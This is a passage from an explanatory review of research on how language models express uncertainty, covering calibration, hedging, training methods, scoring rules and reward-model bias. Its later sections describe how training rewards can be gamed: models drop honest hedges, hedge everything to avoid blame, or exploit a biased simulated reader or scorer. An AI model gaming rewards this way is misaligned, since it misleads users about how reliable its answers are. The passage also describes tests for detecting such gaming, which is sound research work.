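| Token probabilities | (not tested) | 0.71 | 0.78 |
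| Agreement across samples | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | (not tested) | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Stated number | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Unprompted hedges | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Hedges after an instruction to hedge | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Agreement across samples was the most consistent of the estimates tested on all three models. Stated numbers ranged from very good to almost useless. Claude Sonnet 4's stated numbers had an AUC of 0.49, while its hedges had an AUC of 0.82 when the researchers told it to hedge. These are 2025 models, but the variation is a reason to test an estimate on the model that will use it.

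A stated number may also measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to an imaginary user or to reply "I don't know". The models didn't know about this choice when they rated their confidence. Kumaran then compared how well the ratings predicted the choice with how well they predicted correctness:

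$$\text{gap} = \text{AUC}_{\text{choice}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across four models and two sets of questions, the median gap was 0.13 for ratings on a worded scale and 0.20 for numerical ratings, but only 0.02 for token probabilities. Token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the two kinds of rating.

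A gap like this could arise even if a model's confidence is simply a rough estimate of correctness. If the model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict its choices very well. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of each confidence rating that overlapped with token probabilities. What remained still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but predicted whether the answer was correct hardly better than chance. The gap also appeared in four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

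The ratings had some value, since the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. But a developer who trains a model to hedge in line with its stated confidence may be teaching it to express determination.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, step by step

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used agreement across samples instead. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, makes training examples out of the model's own answers:

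1. Ask the model a question ten times.
2. Split each answer into its separate claims.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim as the share of the other nine answers that don't contradict it.
4. Look up the hedge for that level of confidence.
5. Add the hedge to the claim, and put the claims back together.

The researchers then fine-tune the model, training it further on these examples until it produces hedged answers itself in a single attempt.

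The list of hedges comes from a review of studies on how people understand such phrases.

| Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | impossible |
| 10–20% | almost impossible |
| 20–30% | unlikely |
| 30–40% | somewhat doubtful |
| 40–55% | possible |
| 55–70% | likely |
| 70–80% | quite likely |
| 80–90% | very likely |
| 90–100% | certain |

Suppose the question is when the Suez Canal opened. Seven of the ten answers are 1869, two are 1859 (when digging began) and one is 1879.

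| Answer | Samples | Agreement among the other nine | Confidence | Training sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 7 | 6 | 67% | "It is likely that the Suez Canal opened in 1869." |
| 1859 | 2 | 1 | 11% | "It is almost impossible that the Suez Canal opened in 1859." |
| 1879 | 1 | 0 | 0% | "It is impossible that the Suez Canal opened in 1879." |

All ten sentences go into the training data, including the three with wrong dates, because Eikema and colleagues wanted to change only how the model words its answers. Training only on the most common answer would also change which answers it gives. The method needs only a list of questions, without the correct answers.

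The researchers skipped the second step when they built the training data, because at least 98% of the answers made only one claim. They used a small language model to check whether answers contradicted each other. They tried two ways of adding the hedge. In one, another model rewrote the sentence to include it, as in the table. In the other, a template added it at the end, as in "The Suez Canal opened in 1869. It is likely."

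### What the training changed

Eikema and colleagues trained three small open models on 5,654 questions from PopQA, which asks about people and works that are often obscure. Because most answers might fall at one level of confidence, they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence, calculated the faithfulness score described in the first section for each bin, and averaged the results. Perfectly faithful hedging scores 1. A model that always sounds certain averages about 0.5, because it scores close to 0 in the lowest bin and close to 1 in the highest.

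The table shows the results for the largest model, OLMo 2 13B, on PopQA and on two other question sets not used in training.

| Version | Faithfulness: PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Accuracy: PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Original, told to hedge | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
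| Trained, hedge woven in | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Trained, hedge attached | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

Telling the original model to hedge barely helped, while training closed about half the gap to a perfect score. With hedges woven into their answers, the two smaller models also improved on PopQA, from 0.53 to 0.79 and from 0.52 to 0.71. GPT-5 rated how decisive the answers sounded, and its ratings closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 100.

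Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 points compared with the original model, and by up to about 7 points compared with that model when it was told to hedge. However, the accuracy measure counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it, which favours long replies that mention several possibilities.

The scoring also counts "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed the film" as a right answer if he did. The trained model often phrased its answers this way. On PopQA, 34% of its replies described the answer they gave as "impossible", and another 20% as "almost impossible". A reader would take such a sentence as a denial, not as a best guess. When dozens of directors are possible, a name with a 10% chance of being right may be the best lead available, but the word "impossible" would lead the user to discard it.

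That fault lies in the list of phrases and is probably easy to fix. Faithfulness was slightly higher, at 0.80, when the researchers used a different list, running from "highly improbable" through "maybe" to "definite". A developer could likely use wording more like "My best guess, though I'm very unsure, is Woody Allen".

The researchers also trained a version of the model to predict its confidence as a number. It scored 0.81 on PopQA and 0.78 on the other two sets, just above the version that hedges within its answers. Some of that small advantage may come from not needing GPT-5 to turn words into numbers. So a model can learn to convey its confidence about equally well in either form, and the choice between them can depend on how people respond.

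### How a firm mistake can be faithful

Now suppose all ten answers give 1879 as the year the Suez Canal opened, when the correct year is 1869. Because the answers don't contradict each other, the model's confidence is 100% and the training sentence reads "It is certain that the Suez Canal opened in 1879." This sentence gets the highest possible score for faithfulness because its wording matches the model's confidence. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

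Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. They defend faithfulness as a goal partly because it gives a hedge a definite meaning. "I'm sure" means that the model would give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" means that it might well give a different one. A user can test either claim by repeating the question, without knowing the right answer.

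But most users want to know whether the canal opened in 1869, not whether the chatbot would give the same answer again. Repetition is evidence that an answer is correct only to the extent that the model's errors vary between attempts, and a mistake that is common in the training text may turn up every time.

Calibration has the opposite weakness. A model can be perfectly calibrated while giving the same figure for every answer, as Ana did when she wrote "70%" beside all of hers. Its samples may agree completely on some questions and vary widely on others, but its wording would not show the difference. A test of faithfulness would, because it checks each answer separately.

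A useful hedge has to match the model's confidence and also help separate right answers from wrong ones. Eikema and colleagues measured only the match with confidence, so we can't tell from their results how well the trained model's hedges do the second.

Training on a model's own samples avoids one common problem. If a developer writes a fixed set of examples in which the model says "I don't know", some of them will concern facts the model does know. Yona and colleagues point out that such examples teach the model to express false uncertainty, and that the labels become outdated as the model learns more. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning starts with correct labels, but a developer who later trains the model on new facts would have to sample its answers and build the examples again.

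### Matching the words to the truth or to readers

Other researchers have brought in what Faithful Uncertainty Tuning leaves out, which is evidence about readers and about which answers are right.

Tao and colleagues first had four commercial models write sentences at five levels of confidence, then paid people to rate the confidence of 10,000 of them from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence. They used these ratings to train a small model that scores any hedged sentence. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for the best result from asking GPT-5 directly.

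Those figures make the tool look somewhat better than it is. The researchers kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for each level, which left 12,762 of the 50,000. They had good reason to suspect careless ratings, since some people gave 100 to sentences that refused to answer. But the filter also removed genuine disagreement, and Tao and colleagues accept that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

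The researchers created the examples for training a model to hedge separately from the ratings. They asked Qwen3-8B each of 200 questions ten times, assigned each question one of the five levels based on how much the answers disagreed, and paired it with sentences that other models had written at that level. Those models had been given the correct answer, so unlike Eikema and colleagues' examples, the sentences always gave the correct answer, even when they expressed doubt.

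Training raised the AUC of Qwen3-8B's hedges from 0.50 to 0.73 on Natural Questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA. Telling the untrained model to hedge gave a higher AUC on SimpleQA, 0.66.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model alone and rewrite its finished answers. They treat the disagreement between readers as part of a phrase's meaning. Instead of assigning "probably" a single value, they describe it by a spread of values, using a curve called a beta distribution. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, give

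$$\text{average perceived confidence} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} \qquad \text{strength of agreement} = \alpha+\beta$$

Two phrases can have the same average of 70% while readers agree closely about one and hardly at all about the other.

The program first estimates confidence in the finished answer from its wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among 20 samples. It then adjusts the estimate's average using a correction that the researchers fit to questions with known answers. If answers at 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, for example, the correction lowers 90% to about 60%. Next, the program searches a list of phrases for the five whose spread best matches that of the corrected estimate. A language model then rewrites the answer with those phrases as a guide.

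In tests with five open models on three sets of questions, the rewriting worked best when it was based on agreement among samples. It reduced calibration error by 45% to 59% when the correction came from the same set of questions, and by 30% to 62% when it came from a different one. But three language models, rather than human readers, judged the rewritten answers.

The correction can repair calibration, but it cannot improve the AUC of the underlying estimate. It applies the same increasing function to every answer's confidence, so the order of the answers stays the same. If a wrong answer started with higher confidence than a right one, it still has higher confidence afterwards.

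VOCAL, a method by Duan and colleagues, values each phrase by how often the model's answers containing it were right, without changing the model or its answers. In the simplest case, where each answer contains one phrase, if a model wrote "very likely" 40 times and was right 14 times, VOCAL gives the phrase a value of 35%. For rare phrases, it also uses some information from similar ones, and for an answer with several phrases, it averages their values.

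For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the learned value was 68% for "almost certain" and 36% for "very likely", while people take these phrases to mean 92% and 85%. The learned value for "likely" was 0%, which suggests that some of the values rest on very few examples. On school mathematics problems, the learned values gave an AUC of about 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the human values.

This helps software decide which answers to check, but it doesn't help a person who reads "very likely" as 85% unless the assistant also replaces the phrase or prints the learned value beside it.

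| Method | What it changes | What the hedge should match | Needs known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | The model | Agreement among its own answers | No |
| Tuning on other models' hedges | The model | Agreement among its own answers | Yes, inside the training sentences |
| Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration | The finished answer | How often such answers are right | Yes |
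| VOCAL | The value a program gives each phrase | How often answers with that phrase are right | Yes |

None of these studies tested whether people made better decisions with the resulting hedges.

### Rewarding an honest number

Fine-tuning gives a model examples to copy. Reinforcement learning instead scores answers the model writes itself and makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual score for factual questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know".

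Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950. The penalty is the squared distance between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

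Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The average reward is then

$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on what the model reports. It is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best policy is to report the true probability. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.49 if it reports 70%, 0.45 if it reports 50%, and 0.40 if it reports 100%. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

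The formula also gives the model no reason to choose answers it knows are wrong and label them "0%". An honest model earns $p^2$, which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so it gains most by giving its best answer and stating its true confidence in it.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it does not offer that protection. It replaces the squared penalty with the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that had an even chance of being right and said "50%" would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while one that wrote nonsense and said "0%" would get 0. Damani and colleagues show that a penalty with a suitable upper limit, such as the Brier penalty, avoids this danger.

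The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. The table compares this model with a version trained only to answer correctly.

| Measure | Rewarded for being right | Rewarded for confidence too |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
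| Accuracy, six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUC, six other sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Training with the usual reward raised calibration error on the six other sets from 0.40 to 0.46. Adding the penalty roughly halved that error without reducing accuracy, although an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. This training also addresses the weakness Kumaran found in untrained reports of confidence, because it ties the stated number directly to whether answers are right.

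### Adding a reader to score a hedge

The Brier score needs a value for $q$, and "probably" doesn't supply one. To score a hedge, the training has to include somebody, or some program, that reads it and turns it into a number. If a reader takes the hedge to mean $r$, the average reward becomes

$$p^2-(r-p)^2$$

The model now does best by choosing the phrase that the reader will take to mean a probability closest to the model's true chance of being right. In the experiment with IPCC sentences, the typical participant took "likely" to mean 67% and "very likely" to mean 86%. A model with a 75% chance of being right should say "likely" to such a reader, because 67% is closer to 75% than 86% is.

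Real readers differ, and the formula shows what that costs. If their interpretations have an average of $\bar r$ and a variance of $\sigma^2$, the average reward is

$$p^2-(\bar r-p)^2-\sigma^2$$

Suppose interpretations of "likely" have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. That variance adds 0.0225 to the expected squared error, while the 8-point gap between 67% and 75% adds only 0.0064. The model can't reduce the error from variance by being more honest. It can only choose phrases that people agree about, or use a number. People can misinterpret numbers too, since participants in the coloured-dots experiment initially treated "30%" as about 50%. But a number leaves less room for readers to disagree about what the assistant said.

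In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) included a reader in the training. They call a model calibrated if people who read its text make calibrated predictions. They first taught Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to write paragraphs with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...". To make the examples, another model summarised many of Llama's paragraphs on the same topic and set each claim's confidence by how often it appeared.

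The researchers then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to answer a related question by dividing 100% among the possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the share given to the correct answer. If the correct answer was 1869 and the reader gave it 60%, the reward was −0.51. If the reader gave it only 1%, the reward was −4.6. The logarithm is safe here because the model gets no credit for making an error and then disowning it. Its reward increases only when the reader gives the correct answer a larger share.

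People who read the trained model's paragraphs made much better calibrated predictions than people who read paragraphs from a version trained only for factual accuracy, and their answers were about as accurate. The researchers told these readers to ignore what they already knew, which isolates the effect of the text but isn't how people normally read.

The method works only as well as the simulated listener used in training. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) found that models learn to exploit a listener that is overconfident.

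More recent work leaves the reader out of the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to give every sentence a confidence score. The model is rewarded mainly for scores that match the agreement among its samples, with smaller rewards for accuracy and calibration. Another model then rewrites the answer with hedges that fit those scores.

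They also ask the model to predict how faithful its scores are. If it predicts a value $f$ and the true value is $g$, they compute

$$Z = 1-(f-g)^2$$

and multiply the faithfulness part of the learning signal for better-than-average answers by $1 + Z$. An answer whose scores are 80% faithful counts double if the model predicted 80%, and 1.64 times if it predicted 20%. Liu and colleagues report that this extra feedback improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning.

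The method separates the numbers from the words for practical reasons. A model trained with reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few stock phrases, and the usual measure of faithfulness doesn't penalize repetition. A separate wording step also lets a developer tailor the language to doctors or children without retraining the model. Human judges preferred the resulting hedges to those of the strongest rival method 96% of the time, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. But this is a judgement of style, and the puzzle experiment showed that people sometimes prefer the message that serves them worst.

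### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranked outcomes from best to worst in May 2024: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A 2025 revision added a rule of thumb that the assistant should express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does.

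A ranking doesn't settle how doubtful a model must be before it hedges. That depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) shows this with a model trained to write an "uncertain" marker. One version of the reward gave 5 points for an unmarked right answer, 1 for a marked right answer, 0 for a marked wrong answer and −1 for an unmarked wrong answer. These values follow the same order as OpenAI's ranking. With a probability $p$ of being right, the average rewards are

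$$\text{no marker: } 5p-(1-p)=6p-1 \qquad \text{marker: } p$$

so the model gains from the marker only when $p$ is below 20%. If the values were 2, 1, 0 and −3, the order would be the same, but the model should use the marker whenever $p$ is below 75%.

Training with the first set of values raised the share of wrong answers that carried the marker from 39% to 61%, and accuracy rose from 30% to 49%. The published figures imply that the share of right answers with the marker also rose, from about 8% to 18%. A developer who wants an assistant to warn people readily about drug doses but rarely about recipes would have to set different values for each.

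In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence. A model can be transparent without being calibrated. If it gives the same wrong date every time and says it is sure, it is reporting its confidence accurately, but that confidence is too high.

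## How uncertainty signals can be gamed, and tests that catch it

OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to be open about doubt, but a model also learns from how its answers are scored in training. In a common method, people pick the better of two answers. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people or the reward model rate answers lower for including "I'm not sure", the assistant learns to leave it out.

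Rewards like these can spoil style signals in four ways, and some have much better evidence than others:

- **Suppressed hedges:** training removes hedges even from doubtful answers. Researchers have observed the pressure directly.
- **Blanket hedging:** the model hedges everything to avoid blame. Researchers have observed mild forms.
- **Unearned trust:** a humble tone makes people trust the assistant more than its answers deserve. This is mostly argued.
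- **Wording tuned to a simulated reader:** a program understands the hedges as intended, but people don't. The evidence is indirect.

### Raters who mark down doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of overconfidence in models from 2023. They used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies built on 30 common openings, answering questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies expressing certainty 0.82, and hedged replies −1.86.

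They also searched the preference data behind that reward model. In paired comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts expressing certainty. Raters slightly preferred plain texts to those expressing certainty, so the bias was against hedging rather than in favour of certainty.

The gaps in the preference data are weaker evidence than the reward model's scores. Writers tend to hedge when they know less, so some hedged texts may have lost because they were worse. Zhou and colleagues also found that before training on human preferences, GPT-3 and Llama 2 models hedged more than they expressed certainty, and afterwards they did the reverse. That fits the explanation, but the versions may have differed in other ways.

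Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used and one that led a public ranking. They compared replies such as "The answer is Paris" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Paris". If $r$ is the score, a good reward model should give

$$r(\text{right, plain}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, plain})$$

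All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested tended to score a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues didn't train assistants with these reward models, so their study shows the pressure against hedging but not how much it would reduce an assistant's hedging.

They also found a cheap partial fix. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, before scoring it. The researchers took the average difference between these lists for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, scaled it to length 1, and called it $\mathbf{p}$. They then removed that component from every answer:

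$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

After this change, the reward models favoured plain wording on questions they had judged correctly and hedged wording on those they had got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

Human raters are less consistent. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets. They used software to find features that differed between paired answers, then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, allowing for length.

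| Preference data | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Reddit | Is definitive and unqualified | +8 points |
| Community Alignment | Says it depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 point (not significant) |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 points |

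The largest penalty comes from Anthropic's data, which Zhou and colleagues had also used, so it doesn't independently confirm their earlier finding. The penalized feature also combines honest doubt with dodging the question. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so their results provide little evidence of how raters treat answers like "I think it was 1869".

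Developers also use general language models as judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five of them on grading other models' replies against reference answers. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's right answers in plain wording but only 73.7% of the same answers with hedges. GPT-4 Turbo showed no such bias, accepting 86.5% of the plain answers and 88.5% of the hedged ones. These judges are old, and newer ones may do better.

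Nine people graded a sample using the same reference answers, and they were about equally accurate on plain answers (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%). People may therefore penalise hedges mainly when they have to guess whether an answer is right, as chatbot users usually do when they rate one.

A model that stops hedging sounds confident even when it is unsure. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI's replies and asked whether they would rely on each reply or look up the answer. Participants relied on replies with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those whose openings expressed certainty.

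### When a reward makes hedging pay

As with the "uncertain" marker in the previous section, the size of each reward decides when a model should hedge. Suppose a plain answer scores +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while a hedged answer scores +1 if right and only −0.2 if wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average scores are

$$\text{plain: } p-(1-p)=2p-1 \qquad \text{hedged: } p-0.2(1-p)=1.2p-0.2$$

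If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, hedging raises its average score by $0.8(1-p)$, so hedging helps unless the answer is certain to be right. If the score for a hedged right answer is lowered to +0.8, the hedged average becomes $p-0.2$, which beats the unhedged average of $2p-1$ only when $p$ is below 80%.

| Chance of being right | Plain | Hedged, no cost when right | Hedged, small cost when right |
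|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

In general, if a hedge costs $c$ when the answer is right and saves $s$ when it is wrong, and both are positive, hedging pays when

$$p < \frac{s}{s+c}$$

Here $s$ is 0.8 and $c$ is 0.2. With no penalty for hedging, the threshold rises to 100% and the model should hedge everything it isn't certain of.

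*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a similar reward to teach models when to say "I don't know". A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). The paper suggests a λ of 1 for homework help (a 50% threshold) and 100 for medical diagnosis (99%). A λ of 0 gives the usual reward, under which the model should always answer.

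These thresholds assume that the rater notices every error. Suppose instead that the rater notices no errors and takes off 0.2 for a hedge. Every plain answer then scores 1 and every hedged answer 0.8, so the model learns never to hedge, however unsure it is.

Most raters fall somewhere in between. If a rater notices a share $d$ of errors and treats the rest as right answers, the chance of being caught in an error is $d(1-p)$. With the scores above, hedging pays only when that chance exceeds 20%, which means

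$$p < 1-\frac{0.2}{d}$$

If a rater notices only half of the model's errors, the confidence level at which the model learns to stop hedging drops from 80% to 60%. The model learns never to hedge if the rater notices a fifth of the errors or fewer.

AI judges also miss errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a study of training models to describe images, had a judge check the same captions with and without a human-written description for comparison. The judge counted an average of 1.52 false claims per caption with the description and 0.97 without it. If the first count was complete, the judge caught about 64% of the errors without the description, and the threshold in the example would fall to 69%. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) also reports that judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer.

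A judge can also penalise hedges so heavily that they never raise a model's score. Hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of GPT-4's right answers by 19 points, and of its wrong answers from 17.9% to 11.4%. A model rewarded for GPT-4o's approval would therefore lose reward by hedging, whether its answer was right or wrong.

### Hedging everything to avoid blame

*ClaimDiff-RL* shows a mild version of blanket hedging. Its researchers trained a model to write long captions and treated phrases such as "possibly" and "A or B" as errors when the image was clear. They also multiplied the reward by a penalty:

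$$R_{\text{new}} = R \times \exp\bigl(-k\,\max(0,\,n-n_{\text{free}})\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of such phrases, $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and $k$ sets how fast the reward shrinks. Without this penalty, captions had 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words instead of 0.89, or about four instead of two in a 250-word caption. The number of false claims was nearly the same (1.60 per caption without the penalty and 1.52 with it), so the extra hedges didn't come with greater accuracy.

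The captions also became shorter when the judge gave each one a single overall score. They contained fewer false claims but left out more of the important facts. A model can avoid penalties for errors by saying less as well as by hedging, and counting hedges won't detect the omissions.

*CoRe* (2026) describes training a model to rewrite people's video searches. The model began adding clauses that named several things the person might want, because the program scoring the results gave some credit for the extra keywords. These clauses covered several possibilities rather than admitting doubt, but the incentive was similar to the one for gaming uncertainty signals, since naming another possibility raised the score with little penalty.

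A flat penalty on hedges makes sense when a clear image settles the question, but it would punish honest doubt about a fact. A small penalty for hedging right answers, with a larger reward for hedging wrong ones, discourages needless hedges while still allowing useful ones.

### Can a humble tone win too much trust?

A disclaimer might raise trust if people take the admission of possible mistakes as a sign of honesty. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, bases this argument on a survey in which 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short texts about finance, health and AI. The texts had either no disclaimer or one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer on the AI texts warned that the information "may be inaccurate or incomplete".

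Participants rated their trust in the texts at 3.94 out of 5 on average, and at 3.84 for texts about AI. The disclaimer's placement did not significantly affect how much participants thought it had influenced them. The claim that disclaimers can raise trust is based on written comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations.

That is a reason to investigate the effect, but it doesn't establish it. Todkar doesn't report average trust for texts with a disclaimer, so it can't be compared with the average for texts without one. The influence ratings are also hard to interpret, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer. The sample was mostly young, male and highly educated.

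Larger experiments on AI answers mostly provide evidence against Todkar's idea. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a disclaimer made people less likely to accept wrong advice on logic questions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges made people less willing to depend on the assistant. The best support for Todkar's idea comes from Jacka and colleagues' study of speech, in which people rated a hesitant game partner as more competent than a fluent one, although the hesitant partner's "ums" were unrelated to mistakes.

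### Wording that works on a program but not on people

The simulated readers used in some training methods may judge how confident a text sounds differently from people. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* compared four models' ratings of how decisive texts sounded with people's average ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5, the newest of the four, reached only 0.55, so its ratings accounted for about 30% of the variation in people's.

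Errors in a simulated reader may not cancel out, because training can push a model towards the phrases that the simulated reader misinterprets. Suppose it takes both "as far as I know" and "almost certainly" to mean 90%, but people take "as far as I know" to mean 60%. A model that is 90% sure gets the same reward for either phrase. If the reward also favours modest wording, the model will settle on "as far as I know". It will then score as very well calibrated, while people reject answers they should have accepted.

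The reverse is more dangerous. If people read a phrase as confident but the program scores it as uncertain, the model can get credit for a warning that nobody notices.

*Calibrate your listeners!* found that models exploit an overconfident simulated listener, and the search system in *CoRe* exploited its scoring program's bias toward keywords. Neither result shows that a modern assistant's hedges no longer match how people understand them. Even a better scoring program wouldn't remove the disagreement among readers that Tao and colleagues describe.

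### Numbers can be gamed too

Percentages may be no safer than words, because raters who like confidence may reward "95%" over "60%" just as they reward a plain answer over a hedged one.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour appropriate confidence labels by adding "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers. A good reward model should favour the high label when it has identified the right answer and a lower one when it hasn't. Across the five models, the correlation between the favoured label and the model's correctness ranged from about 0 to 0.35. The researchers used words instead of numbers because some reward models favoured particular numbers.

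The objection is right about how training can go wrong. Numbers still have an advantage when developers check the results, because developers can use a proper scoring rule to compare them directly with outcomes. Scoring a word like "probably" also requires a reader to interpret it, and the model can learn that reader's quirks.

Percentages are harder to game than phrases only when we can find out which answers are right. When an assistant advises someone on whether to change careers, there may never be a clear outcome to score, and a percentage is then as easy to game as a phrase. A test of percentages also has to measure discrimination, which is whether the model gives higher percentages to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Otherwise, a model that is right 70% of the time could pass by writing "70%" every time.

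### Counting right answers at each level of hedging

The most basic test of a style signal needs a few hundred questions with known answers. A developer sorts the model's answers by how strongly they hedge and counts how many are right at each level. If answers with "I'm not sure" are right as often as answers without it, the phrase gives users no information about accuracy.

Comparing how often a model hedges its right and wrong answers can help detect gaming. *Wrong with Confidence* tested five open models and found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Suppressing hedges would push both figures towards zero, and hedging everything would push both towards 100%. Better-targeted hedging would widen the gap between them.

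The reward favors hedging when an answer is less than 80% likely to be right. Only about 60% of the study's unhedged answers were right, so under that reward many of them should have been hedged too.

Some of the test questions should be unclear. *Wrong with Confidence* removed a key detail from each of its 142 questions, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they did answer, 52% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the full questions. Yet they didn't hedge their wrong answers significantly more often (27%, compared with 22% for the full questions).

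In the same study, two graders marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, although the rules said to count them as no answer. Both made this mistake on all 19 such replies in the sample they shared, so checking whether they agreed couldn't reveal it. A later review changed 247 labels. A reward with the same fault would teach a model to guess instead of asking.

Developers need to count how often confident answers are wrong in each language separately. Rathi and colleagues told GPT-4o to express its certainty and found that answers with its strongest expressions of certainty were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Part of that gap arose because GPT-4o was less accurate in Mandarin overall. Two Llama 3.1 models did worse, because their answers were about equally accurate whatever level of certainty they expressed.

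### Changing only the cue

Counting hedges can show that they are badly placed, but not whether the training rewards caused this. To find out, a developer can write the same answer with and without a hedge and have the raters or the reward model score both versions. Any difference in score must come from the hedge.

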